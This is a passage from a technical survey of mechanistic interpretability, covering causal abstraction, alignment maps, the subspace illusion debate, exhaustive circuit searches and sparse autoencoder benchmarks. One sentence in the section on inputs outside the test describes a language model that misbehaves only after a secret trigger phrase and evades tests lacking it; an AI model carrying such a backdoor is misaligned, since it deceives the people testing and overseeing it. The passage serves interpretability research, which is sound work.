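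Even with non-linear maps, IIA stayed near 50% for one algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same hidden state, so the hidden states probably still encoded the first object's identity. However, training had pushed the hidden states of inputs with the same answer very close together. In the first layer, the closest pair with the same answer was about 0.0006 apart, compared with 0.024 for the closest pair with different answers. The map could fit 1,000 training swaps with an IIA above 99%, but with 1.28 million it didn't exceed 55% even on the training data. A low IIA can therefore reflect the limits of the map as well as those of the network.

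### Perfect scores on random language models

The experiments on language models used indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Replacing its value with the value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver changes the predicted answer to "Kristi". The evaluation only compares the two names, so guessing scores about 50%.

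Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models from 2023, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They intervened at a middle layer, let the variable take up half of that layer's dimensions, and trained each map on a million swaps. Only the two larger models learn the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised versions of all four. The fully trained 31M and 70M models scored lower than their random versions, perhaps because the hidden states of small models bunch together late in training and become harder to tell apart.

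Checkpoints of the 410M model show how the result depends on the map:

| Alignment map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| RevNet with 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| RevNet with 4 layers | Mostly nearly perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet with 1 or 2 layers | Rises to perfect as training goes on |
| Linear | Follows the model's accuracy and approaches perfect only after full training |

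The model starts to solve the task around step 3,000. The 8-layer map can't show when this happens, because its score hardly changes. The linear map's score changes with the model's ability, which might suggest that the model encodes the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

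Failed alignments can also mislead. The training loss of the map for the random 31M model stayed flat between about steps 4,000 and 6,000, then suddenly dropped. Stopping at step 6,000 would have made the random model look impossible to align. The researchers also repeated the 410M experiment on five models trained from different random seeds. One of these learned the task but could not be aligned even with a non-linear map, and they suspect that the map was poorly trained.

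A further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. If a, b and c each stand for the equality of two objects, then "(a and b) or (b and c)" always gives the same answer as "b and (a or c)", but the intermediate steps are different. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to encode the steps of the longer formula in its second layer, and another to encode those of the shorter one. Then they tested both algorithms on both networks. From the second layer on, the results were roughly as follows:

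| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Linear map, right algorithm | Linear map, wrong algorithm | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | 100% | 75% | Almost no difference between the two |
| b and (a or c) | 100% | 65% | 100% for both |

This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the random networks provide, since one could object that nobody would look for an algorithm in an untrained network. These networks had learned the task and used one of the two algorithms, but the non-linear map still didn't reveal which. The linear map did, although a researcher who had considered only the wrong algorithm might have found 75% encouraging.

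### Does testing on new inputs help?

Under fairly weak assumptions, Sutter and colleagues also prove that for any network and any algorithm, some map aligns the two. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and the proof does not guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data. The perfect scores may also reflect overfitting. The learned maps did work on unseen sentences, but the names in those sentences had appeared in training.

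When the researchers used different names for training and testing, even non-linear maps could no longer align the random 410M model. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map fairly high. Testing with new names separated the trained model from the random one, which the ordinary test hadn't done. The transfer tests on Alpaca are good evidence for the same reason.

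Testing on new inputs can reveal that a map has memorised particular names, but not that it has learned to do the computation itself, as in the example with the spare number s. In the equality task, the objects are random vectors, so practically every object in the test set is new, yet the maps still scored above 80% on an untrained network. In the networks with known algorithms, the wrong algorithm also got a nearly perfect score on new vectors when the map was non-linear.

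Restricting the map to linear functions removes most of this freedom. But linear methods sometimes scored above chance on random networks in earlier studies, and a linear subspace can mislead in a different way.

### The subspace illusion

Suppose that a hidden state has two coordinates and equals (z, 0) on every input, while the output depends only on the second coordinate. The network ignores its input, and its output is always 0. We take a base input with z = −1 and a source input with z = +1, and swap different parts of the state:

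| Part taken from the source | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

To get the last row, we project both states onto the direction (1, 1)/√2, which gives 1/√2 for the source and −1/√2 for the base. Multiplying the difference, √2, by the direction gives (1, 1), and adding this to the base state (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The patch has changed the output through a coordinate that no input uses.

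*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an interpretability illusion involving two coordinates. The first is causally disconnected, so it differs between inputs but affects nothing. The second is dormant, so it could affect the output but never varies. The diagonal direction between them varies with the input because of the first coordinate and can affect the output because of the second. DAS looks for directions that change the output as predicted, so it may well choose this one.

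They looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification, a task whose mechanism in this model Wang and colleagues had traced in 2023. Some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 detect the position of the repeated name. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. These heads write the position to the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output, and heads in later layers read it there and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads and contributes almost nothing to the task. Its 3,072 units feed into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden state are causally disconnected from its output.

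Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the percentage by which each swap reduced the difference between the right name's logit and the other name's. A 100% reduction means that the two logits are equal on average.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
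|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the main name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the toy example. Most of its effect disappears without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP state slightly strengthens the preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most shifts the attention of the name-copying heads is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. DAS therefore found a misleading direction in the MLP and a faithful one in the residual stream. The test sentences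 used new names, objects and templates, so overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain the difference.

Makelov and colleagues also ran a random control on the MLP alone. They replaced its weights with random matrices and could still find a direction in it, with an even stronger effect than with the original weights. A random MLP can't have learned to represent name position, but it receives the signal that earlier heads have written to the residual stream, and its output can influence later heads. This is apparently enough for such a direction to exist. The researchers expect similar directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

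The same effect may explain why facts can be edited in layers that don't seem to store them. ROME (2022) changes a fact in a language model by making a small edit to the weights of one MLP, and other researchers had found that it works even in such layers. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost completely stopped working. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer.

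### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how networks distribute information, and that a good method should find them. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, whose hidden state is (x, 0, x) and whose output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The direction (0, 0, 1) should be faithful because the third unit carries the signal. Replacing its value for x = 1 with its value for x = 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. But if we keep only the part of this direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rises only to 1.8, 20% of the full increase. The test for illusions therefore seems to reject a correct direction.

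This result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector to length one. Makelov and colleagues define the swap on the subspace, which requires a unit vector. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling and expect it to make the apparent illusion larger. In this network, rescaling removes the illusion, because the output is 5 again. The misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5. Only one direction can affect the network's single output, so both tests swap the same direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one keeps. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on up to 768 directions, the test does tell the two cases apart.

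Wu and colleagues' other objection, that the MLP direction has a low IIA, is stronger. GPT-2 does the task with 91.6% accuracy, and the direction flips only 4.2% of its answers. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any structure, whereas their own study of Alpaca had IIAs of around 85%. Anyone who judged the direction by its IIA would have rejected it. Makelov and colleagues argue that a circuit often spreads a signal over several components, so a single component that halves the model's preference matters even if it flips few answers. They also found misleading directions for factual recall, such as directions meant to make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and these often changed the answer. Low IIA is therefore a reasonable objection to the first experiment, but it doesn't refute the factual recall results.

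Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. A network that computes x − x + x copies its input in two ways, and the choice of coordinates determines which copy looks real. Makelov and colleagues accept this for their toy network, and acknowledge that the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the name position and cancel each other out. They think this is unlikely because it would have to happen in nearly every MLP along the path, and because subspace patching also works when the MLP weights are random. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the DAS paper and the reply, later co-authored the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), so the two sides may disagree less than the papers' titles suggest.

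Whether the experiment is misleading depends on the claim it is used to support. It shows that the MLP direction influences the output, which is useful for steering the model. But it is poor evidence that the model uses this MLP to track name position when nobody intervenes.

### Hidden states that no input produces

Swapping a whole hidden state always gives a state that some real input produces, but swapping part of one may not. In the first toy network of this reference, replacing h1 gave the hidden state (9, 2), which the input (5.5, 3.5) also produces. In the network with states of the form (z, 0), the swap gave (0, 1), which lies at least one unit away from every state the network can reach. Wu and colleagues' statement that interchange interventions stay among the reachable states by construction is therefore true of whole-state swaps but not of all partial ones.

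Researchers can't list the reachable states of a large model, so they need indirect measures. Makelov and colleagues measured how far the layer 8 MLP's output pointed along the direction that shifts the attention of the name-copying heads. Normally this differed only slightly between sentences with the two orders of names, but after the swap the difference was large and had the opposite sign. These later heads were therefore responding to a signal that the MLP doesn't normally produce.

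Comparing a partial swap with a swap of the whole component is a quick check for this. If the partial swap changes the output and the whole swap doesn't, as in the MLP, the effect may come from an unnatural combination or from two real signals that normally cancel. The comparison can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, where this problem is less likely. Everything that earlier layers compute for a token passes through it, so none of it can bypass the intervention. They also recommend checking which components write to a direction and which read from it, since the final output doesn't reveal this. Non-linear maps may need such checks even more, because they are more flexible and can produce unusual states without lowering IIA.

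## Proofs and exhaustive searches: how many explanations fit one network

In the control experiments, flexible maps aligned algorithms with networks that had learned nothing. A proof shows how far such alignment can go in principle. Exhaustive searches of very small networks show that many explanations can pass the same tests even without flexible maps. Both results depend on the definition of an abstraction.

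### What counts as an abstraction

Sutter and colleagues build the definition in steps, starting from work by Beckers and Halpern (2019). The toy network has hidden units h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, and it outputs h1 + h2. The proposed algorithm stores x1 in a variable u and x2 in a variable v, then outputs 2·u.

An abstraction map, written τ, translates every state of the network into a state of the algorithm. Here it translates the hidden state (4, 2) into u = 3 and v = 1. Interventions have to translate as well. Fixing part of the network's state leaves a set of possible states, and so does fixing a variable of the algorithm. The two interventions match if τ maps the first set exactly onto the second. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under τ if τ reaches every state of the algorithm and matching interventions have matching effects. It is a strong abstraction if this holds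 for every possible intervention on the algorithm.

A map like this can mix all the units together, and it then reveals little about where the network keeps each variable. A constructive abstraction therefore gives each variable a separate group of units, and the variable's value depends only on that group. The algorithm with u and v fails this requirement because neither h1 nor h2 determines x1 by itself.

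A distributed abstraction passes each layer through an invertible alignment map, and the new coordinates must then meet the same requirement as in a constructive abstraction. The coordinates (h1 + h2)/2 and (h1 − h2)/2 separate u from v, so the algorithm is a distributed abstraction of the toy network. Every constructive abstraction is also a distributed one, because the alignment map can leave the state unchanged.

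The definitions so far cover every value a variable could take, so setting u to 1,000 should give 2,000 even if no input ever has x1 = 1,000. In practice, researchers only insert values that arise when the network runs on real inputs, possibly with other such interventions already in place. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting notion an input-restricted distributed abstraction, and interchange interventions test for it. The restriction applies only to the inserted value, so the mixed state can still be one that no input produces, and the proof relies on this.

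### Any algorithm fits any network

The theorem says that any algorithm for a task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The inputs are countable, which means that one could number them. This is true of finite strings of text and of images with a fixed resolution.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never give the same hidden state. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost surely true of transformers with random weights, although other networks can violate it.
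3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some hidden state at that layer makes the network give it. Language models may not satisfy this for every token in a large vocabulary, but they seem to in practice.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each variable a unit of its own in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

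The untrained language models in the control experiments don't meet the fifth assumption, so their perfect scores are an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't cover.

A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose that a network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1, and that it has a hidden layer with two units. The proposed algorithm stores a in a variable m and then computes m XOR b. We don't know whether the network does anything of the kind. The alignment map numbers the four inputs and writes the number into both of its coordinates:

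| Input (a, b) | Coordinates | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (3, 3) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | 0 |

The first coordinate belongs to m and determines its value, since 1 and 2 mean that a is 0, while 3 and 4 mean that a is 1. The second coordinate is spare. If the base input is (0, 0) and the source input is (1, 1), swapping the first coordinate gives (4, 1). No input has these coordinates, so we can choose which hidden state the inverse map returns for them. The algorithm predicts 1 XOR 0 = 1. By the third assumption, some hidden states make the network output 1, and we choose one that no input produces. The other 11 mixed pairs work the same way.

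A different algorithm changes only the choices. For example, if m stores "a and b" and the output is "(a or b) and not m", the algorithm predicts 0 for (4, 1), so the map sends (4, 1) to a hidden state that makes the network output 0. The list of choices contains the whole algorithm, and the network only supplies hidden states for each answer.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. There are countably many inputs and mixtures but uncountably many hidden states for each answer, so an unused state that gives the right answer is always available. The spare unit preserves the values of earlier variables from one layer to the next.

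The proof gives no reason to think that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a map learned on some inputs would work on others. In the equality task, the list for the 1.28 million inputs that Sutter and colleagues checked would have about 1.6 trillion entries. The proof also assumes that activations are real numbers with unlimited precision. A 32-bit number has about four billion values, which is enough to label 1.28 million inputs but not every possible text. The learned maps still worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, and Sutter and colleagues leave open why. The theorem does show that the existence of a perfect alignment is not by itself evidence that the network implements an algorithm. Any evidence has to come from the restrictions on the map or from how well it works on new inputs.

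### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided flexible maps. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output to compute XOR. Its 18 connections have 262,144 possible subsets, few enough for a computer to check them all. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways.

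The circuit-first search looks for parts of the network that still compute XOR when the researchers delete everything else. It then interprets each unit in such a circuit as a logic gate by looking for a threshold that separates the activations where the gate should output 1 from those where it should output 0. The algorithm-first search starts with a logical formula, tries every placement of its intermediate variables in the network's units, and keeps the placements with an IIA of 100%.

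In the first network, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For the other search, the researchers proposed just two formulas, and both passed, with 159 perfect placements between them. A second network of the same size had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. For that network, the researchers tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth, and four passed.

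Some of the ambiguity comes from forcing a graded quantity into two values, as one circuit in the second network shows. A threshold of −0.003 makes one of the circuit's units a gate for "not both inputs are 1", while a threshold of 0.321 makes the same unit a gate for "neither input is 1". The unit's activation evidently falls as more inputs are 1, and each threshold divides this scale at a different point. "The unit tracks how many inputs are 1" might be the best description, but it wasn't among the candidates because it isn't a logic gate.

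The four formulas that passed also have more in common than the count suggests:

| Formula in words | Perfect placements |
|---|---|
| Not both, and at least one | 2 |
| Not (both or neither) | 2 |
| Not (both or neither), and at least one | 4 |
| Not ((both or neither) or neither) | 4 |

If we swap the labels 0 and 1 on the intermediate variables, the second formula becomes the first and the fourth becomes the third. This leaves two algorithms, one of which merely repeats the check that at least one input is 1. In all 12 placements, the same unit in the first hidden layer separates the case where both inputs are 1 from the rest. Either of the other two units in that layer can represent "at least one", which partly explains why multiple placements remain. The search therefore can't single out one formula, but much of what the first hidden layer does is the same under all the surviving formulas.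 Testing with interventions also rejected 52 of the 56 formulas, whereas the circuit-first search, which only checks that labels are consistent with activations, accepted more than a hundred thousand interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to save time.

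Changing the training conditions had mixed effects on the number of explanations. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. It did not significantly change the algorithm-first results. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity for each gate. Language models are much larger but also learn many tasks, so scale could either increase or reduce the number of explanations.

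The one larger network in the study distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Exhaustive search was feasible only in its last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209. This shows that a larger network can contain a small ambiguous part, but not how ambiguous its other layers are.

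Méloux and colleagues don't insist that explanations be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any of several. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. However, two explanations of a network may predict the same results on every test so far and different results on the next. In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and it seems arbitrary to reject a different explanation only because it has one extra node.

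### Constraining the alignment map

The simplest way to avoid the theorem's result is to allow only linear maps. A 16-by-16 orthogonal matrix has 120 free parameters, too few to store a list with a trillion entries. In the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use a known algorithm, linear maps distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one when non-linear maps could not.

Requiring linear maps doesn't make the explanation unique, though. Méloux and colleagues placed variables directly in units, without a rotation, and still found several formulas that passed. Linear maps can also miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some recurrent networks store sequences this way. A linear map can pick out the plane containing a circle of months, so that kind of encoding is less of a problem.

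Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, as they already do with probes. They have never agreed on how to do this for probes. Some have measured how much a probe can memorise, some have counted the bits needed to describe the probe and its errors, and others have plotted accuracy against complexity.

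Constraints could also come from knowledge of the subject matter. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking them from linguistics, especially phonology (the study of speech sounds) and morphology (the study of word structure). Such a constraint might use voicing, the single feature by which phonologists distinguish b from p and d from t. If an alignment map learned only from b and p captures voicing, the same swap should also turn t into d. A map that only lists the right outputs for b and p would probably fail this test.

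This is a useful test because the theory predicts the result before anyone looks for an alignment. A failure is harder to interpret, since the map may be wrong or the model may not use the linguists' categories. In Llama's month arithmetic, for example, the calendar suggests a circle with twelve positions, but a constraint based on that circle would have excluded the ordinary addition that the model actually uses. Domain theory is probably safer for suggesting hypotheses than for rejecting maps.

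### Inputs outside the test

Some wrong explanations count as valid abstractions even with the simplest possible map. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* presents a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which causes the output. An algorithm in which the other input causes the output still counts as a valid abstraction of the model.

The toy network that doubles x1 has the same problem if we run it only on inputs where x1 equals x2, such as (3, 3) and (7, 7). Their hidden states are (6, 0) and (14, 0). Swapping the second state into the first run changes the output from 6 to 14, as "double x2" predicts. Every other interchange intervention on these inputs also agrees with "double x2". The input (3, 5) shows that this explanation is wrong, because the network outputs 6 and "double x2" predicts 10.

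The discussion below the post generalises the puzzle. Suppose that an algorithm is a valid abstraction of a network on n inputs. We can always define a second network that agrees with the first on those n inputs but behaves differently on input n + 1. The algorithm is a valid abstraction of the second network on the first n inputs but not on input n + 1. A practical example would be a language model that misbehaves only after a secret trigger phrase. If none of the test prompts contains the phrase, the tests can't distinguish this model from one without the trigger.

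One commenter suggests that every explanation should state the inputs it covers. "Double x2" would then predict correctly, because it would apply only when x1 = x2. This would also allow explanations of typical behaviour in models that fail on unusual inputs, which seems reasonable. The post's author agrees that the condition makes the predictions correct, but not that it makes the explanation correct, because the network computes its output from x1 even when the two inputs are equal. The n + 1 construction worries the author less, since nobody should expect an abstraction to guarantee anything about new inputs without further assumptions.

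### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Even if several algorithms fit a network equally well, researchers can still ask whether two networks share them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They estimate equivalence with a score called congruity, which doesn't require writing down the algorithm.

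The method first makes variants of each model by changing components that play no part in the behaviour, on the assumption that these changes leave the algorithm intact. It then measures how well a linear transformation can turn one model's hidden states into another's. Each round asks whether the first model is closer to its own variant than to the second model, and then asks the same about the second model. If s is the number of times the answer is yes over n rounds, then

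congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

When both models are always closer to their own variants, s is 2n and congruity is 0. When each model is closer to its own variants only about half the time, s is close to n and congruity is close to 1, so hidden states alone can't distinguish the two models.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and hard-coded each as a transformer. They generated 100 variants of each with different weights and architectures, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

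Earlier work had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for indirect object identification, while Pythia models of various sizes use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this result is right, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to Pythia-2.8B, which is about 17 times as large. But the two families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their hidden states less similar whatever algorithm they use. The experiment with known algorithms is better evidence because the architecture varied while the algorithm stayed the same.

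A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next token in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar, but no different for articles and prepositions. This suggests that a simple task can help explain part of a complicated one, although the researchers chose the token groups by intuition.

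Sun and Toneva also prove two bounds on the distance between two interpretations, which measures how far an implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other. Leaving out some details, they are

distance ≤ K1 + K2 + D + error

distance ≥ (D − error) / (L + 1)

D is the distance between the hidden states of the two models, and L limits how much the hidden states can change when the circuit changes slightly. K1 and K2 measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ from one another. The two bounds have different error terms, but both assume that the two models give similar outputs. The second bound implies that models with very different hidden states have different interpretations, unless the errors or L are large. The first bound lets us infer similar interpretations from similar hidden states, but only if K1 and K2 are small. K1 and K2 are large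 when an interpretation is so vague that very different networks implement it.

The theorem therefore still applies to this approach. If any alignment map is allowed, almost any network implements any algorithm and all interpretations of a task become equivalent, so the maps must still be restricted. For the language models, the method also requires a list of components that don't matter. Sun and Toneva took this list from earlier circuit studies for indirect object identification, and searched for the part-of-speech circuit in GPT-2 themselves. The enumeration study found that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, so the list may depend on which circuit researchers found. Congruity compares hidden states only on the chosen prompts, so it can't rule out differences on other inputs either.

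### Assumptions that let a claim generalise

Joshi and colleagues argue that a claim about a mechanism should state its estimand, intervention class and equivalence class. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of changes to the network that the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For the second XOR network, the estimand might be the formula the network uses, the interventions are swaps of unit activations between inputs, and the equivalence class contains the four surviving formulas. The evidence isn't enough to determine which of the four the network uses. It is enough to identify the unit that separates "both" from the rest, because that unit is the same in all four.

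They use causal representation learning to say when such a claim carries over to new conditions. This field assumes that underlying variables c generate the data x through an unknown function, x = g(c), and looks for conditions under which the data determine c, typically up to the order and scale of the variables. This is impossible without further assumptions, which usually include having data in which interventions have changed the variables in different ways.

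Their example is the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. It provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the training pairs, what it recovers will match neither one separately. The same difficulty arose with x1 and x2, and the remedy is similar. Pairs in which only one of the two concepts changes would distinguish sentiment from topic, just as an input like (3, 5) distinguishes x1 from x2.

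Nobody has a list of the true concepts for a language model, so researchers cannot directly check that the training pairs vary them separately. Joshi and colleagues suggest asking instead what a given set of interactions can reveal. A magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, and only a magnet distinguishes them. Similarly, a network may contain a distinction that none of the available prompts or interventions reveals.

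A guarantee of this kind holds only if its assumptions hold. Researchers can use it to decide which inputs to collect, but testing a finite set of inputs cannot rule out that the network will behave differently on another input. Anyone who extends an explanation beyond the tested inputs assumes that the network handles new inputs by the same mechanism.

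## Tests on data and networks with a known answer

The exhaustive searches left several possible explanations for almost every network, and nobody could tell which was right. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating activations from features they have chosen, or building a network to implement a particular algorithm, and then checking whether a method recovers those features or that algorithm.

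### Activations as sparse sums

Most tests with planted features use the same model of activations that SAEs assume. An activation vector a is a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, plus a constant offset b and perhaps some noise:

a = c₁·d₁ + c₂·d₂ + … + c_N·d_N + b + noise

Each direction dᵢ has length one and represents one latent feature. The coefficient cᵢ is that feature's strength on the current input, and is zero for all but a few features. Under superposition, there are more features (N) than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be orthogonal.

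An SAE has to work out the directions and the strengths from the activations alone. Its encoder converts an activation into a long list of numbers f, called latents, and its decoder turns that list back into an activation â:

f = σ(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

In the simplest design, σ sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction the SAE has learned, which ideally matches one of the true directions. Training minimises

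loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is the sparsity penalty, which in the standard design is the sum of the latents' sizes, and λ sets its weight. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the k largest latents, BatchTopK SAEs apply the same limit on average over a batch, and JumpReLU SAEs set a latent to zero when it is below its own threshold. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the activation from only the first part of its list of latents, which moves common features to the front of the list.

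The loss used to train an SAE measures only how accurately it reconstructs activations and how few latents it uses, so an SAE can achieve a low loss even if its directions don't match the true features.

### Why one pass may not be enough

The encoder computes each latent with one weighted sum and one cut-off. A dictionary with three directions in a plane is enough to defeat it:

p = (1, 0), q = (0, 1), r = (0.6, 0.8)

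Suppose only one feature is active at a time, at any strength. A latent for r must stay at zero whenever p or q is active alone, so its weighted sum can't be positive on either direction. But r equals 0.6·p + 0.8·q, so the sum can't be positive on r either, and the latent never fires. A search through the dictionary can still identify r, because the activation (1.2, 1.6) is exactly 2·r and any other description needs two features. O'Neill and colleagues call the encoder's shortfall the amortisation gap, because the encoder applies one formula to all activations instead of searching separately for each.

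Matching pursuit SAEs do search, by picking the direction with the largest projection, subtracting its contribution, and repeating with what is left. For 2·r, this gives the right answer in one step. If p and q are both active at strength 1, however, the activation is (1, 1), and the largest projection is onto r (1.4, compared with 1 for p and for q). Subtracting it leaves (0.16, −0.12), and the next step picks p at a strength of 0.16. The two steps account for over 99% of the activation's squared length, but they put nearly all the weight on r, which isn't active, and none on q, which is.

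### Sixteen thousand planted features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. Each sample's active features are drawn at random, but some features tend to occur together. The most common feature is active in 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%, and an average of 34 features are active per sample. Two thirds of the features are arranged in trees, where a child feature can be active only if its parent is, just as an animal can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Children of the same parent are never active together.

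They used three main scores. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the learned directions are right. It pairs each one with a different true direction and averages the cosine similarities of the best pairing. A random direction would have a similarity of roughly 0.15 with its nearest true feature, so an SAE that has learned nothing would score about 0.15. F1 treats each latent as a detector of its matched feature. It combines precision, the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires.

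Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples. None came close to recovering the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs were best at matching the feature directions and at detecting the features, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but scored badly on recovery. When the same features were packed into fewer dimensions, which increases the overlap between them, the explained variance of the matching pursuit SAEs went up while their MCC and F1 went down. These SAEs were apparently doing at scale what the search did with (1, 1).

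Allowing more latents to fire at once raised recall and lowered precision in every SAE design. Logistic regression probes trained on the same activations reached an average F1 of 0.97. The comparison is uneven because the probes had labels for when each feature was active and covered only the 4,096 most common features. But each probe, like each latent in a one-pass encoder, computes one weighted sum and applies one cut-off. So, at least for common features, the limits of a one-pass encoder explain little of the SAEs' shortfall on these data, and what the SAEs learn in training seems to matter more.

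### Correlated features and the wrong dictionary size

An SAE with 4,096 latents can't give each of 16,384 features its own latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this mismatch because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Mixing features in one latent can then lower the reconstruction error. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" are perpendicular features, both of strength 1 when active, and half of all dogs are golden retrievers. If the SAE has one latent for the two and gives it the direction of "dog", the squared error is 0 for half the dogs and 1 for the rest, an average of 0.5. If it adds half of "golden retriever" to that direction, the error is 0.25 for every dog. Training therefore pushes the latent toward the mixture, an effect known as feature hedging.

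Adding a second latent removes the error but may not separate the features. If each feature has its own latent, a golden retriever activates both at strength 1, and the standard penalty is 2. The SAE can instead learn one latent for the combined direction "dog and golden retriever", which reconstructs the same activation at strength 1.41. The "dog" latent then stays at zero for golden retrievers. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. Researchers call this feature absorption. The "dog" latent now fires for every dog except golden retrievers, but someone who reads its top examples would probably still label it "dog".

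In the benchmark, stronger correlations between features raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1. The effect was fairly small and didn't change the ranking of the designs. More variable feature strengths improved the learned directions but worsened detection, because weak occurrences of a feature are hard to distinguish from overlap with other features.

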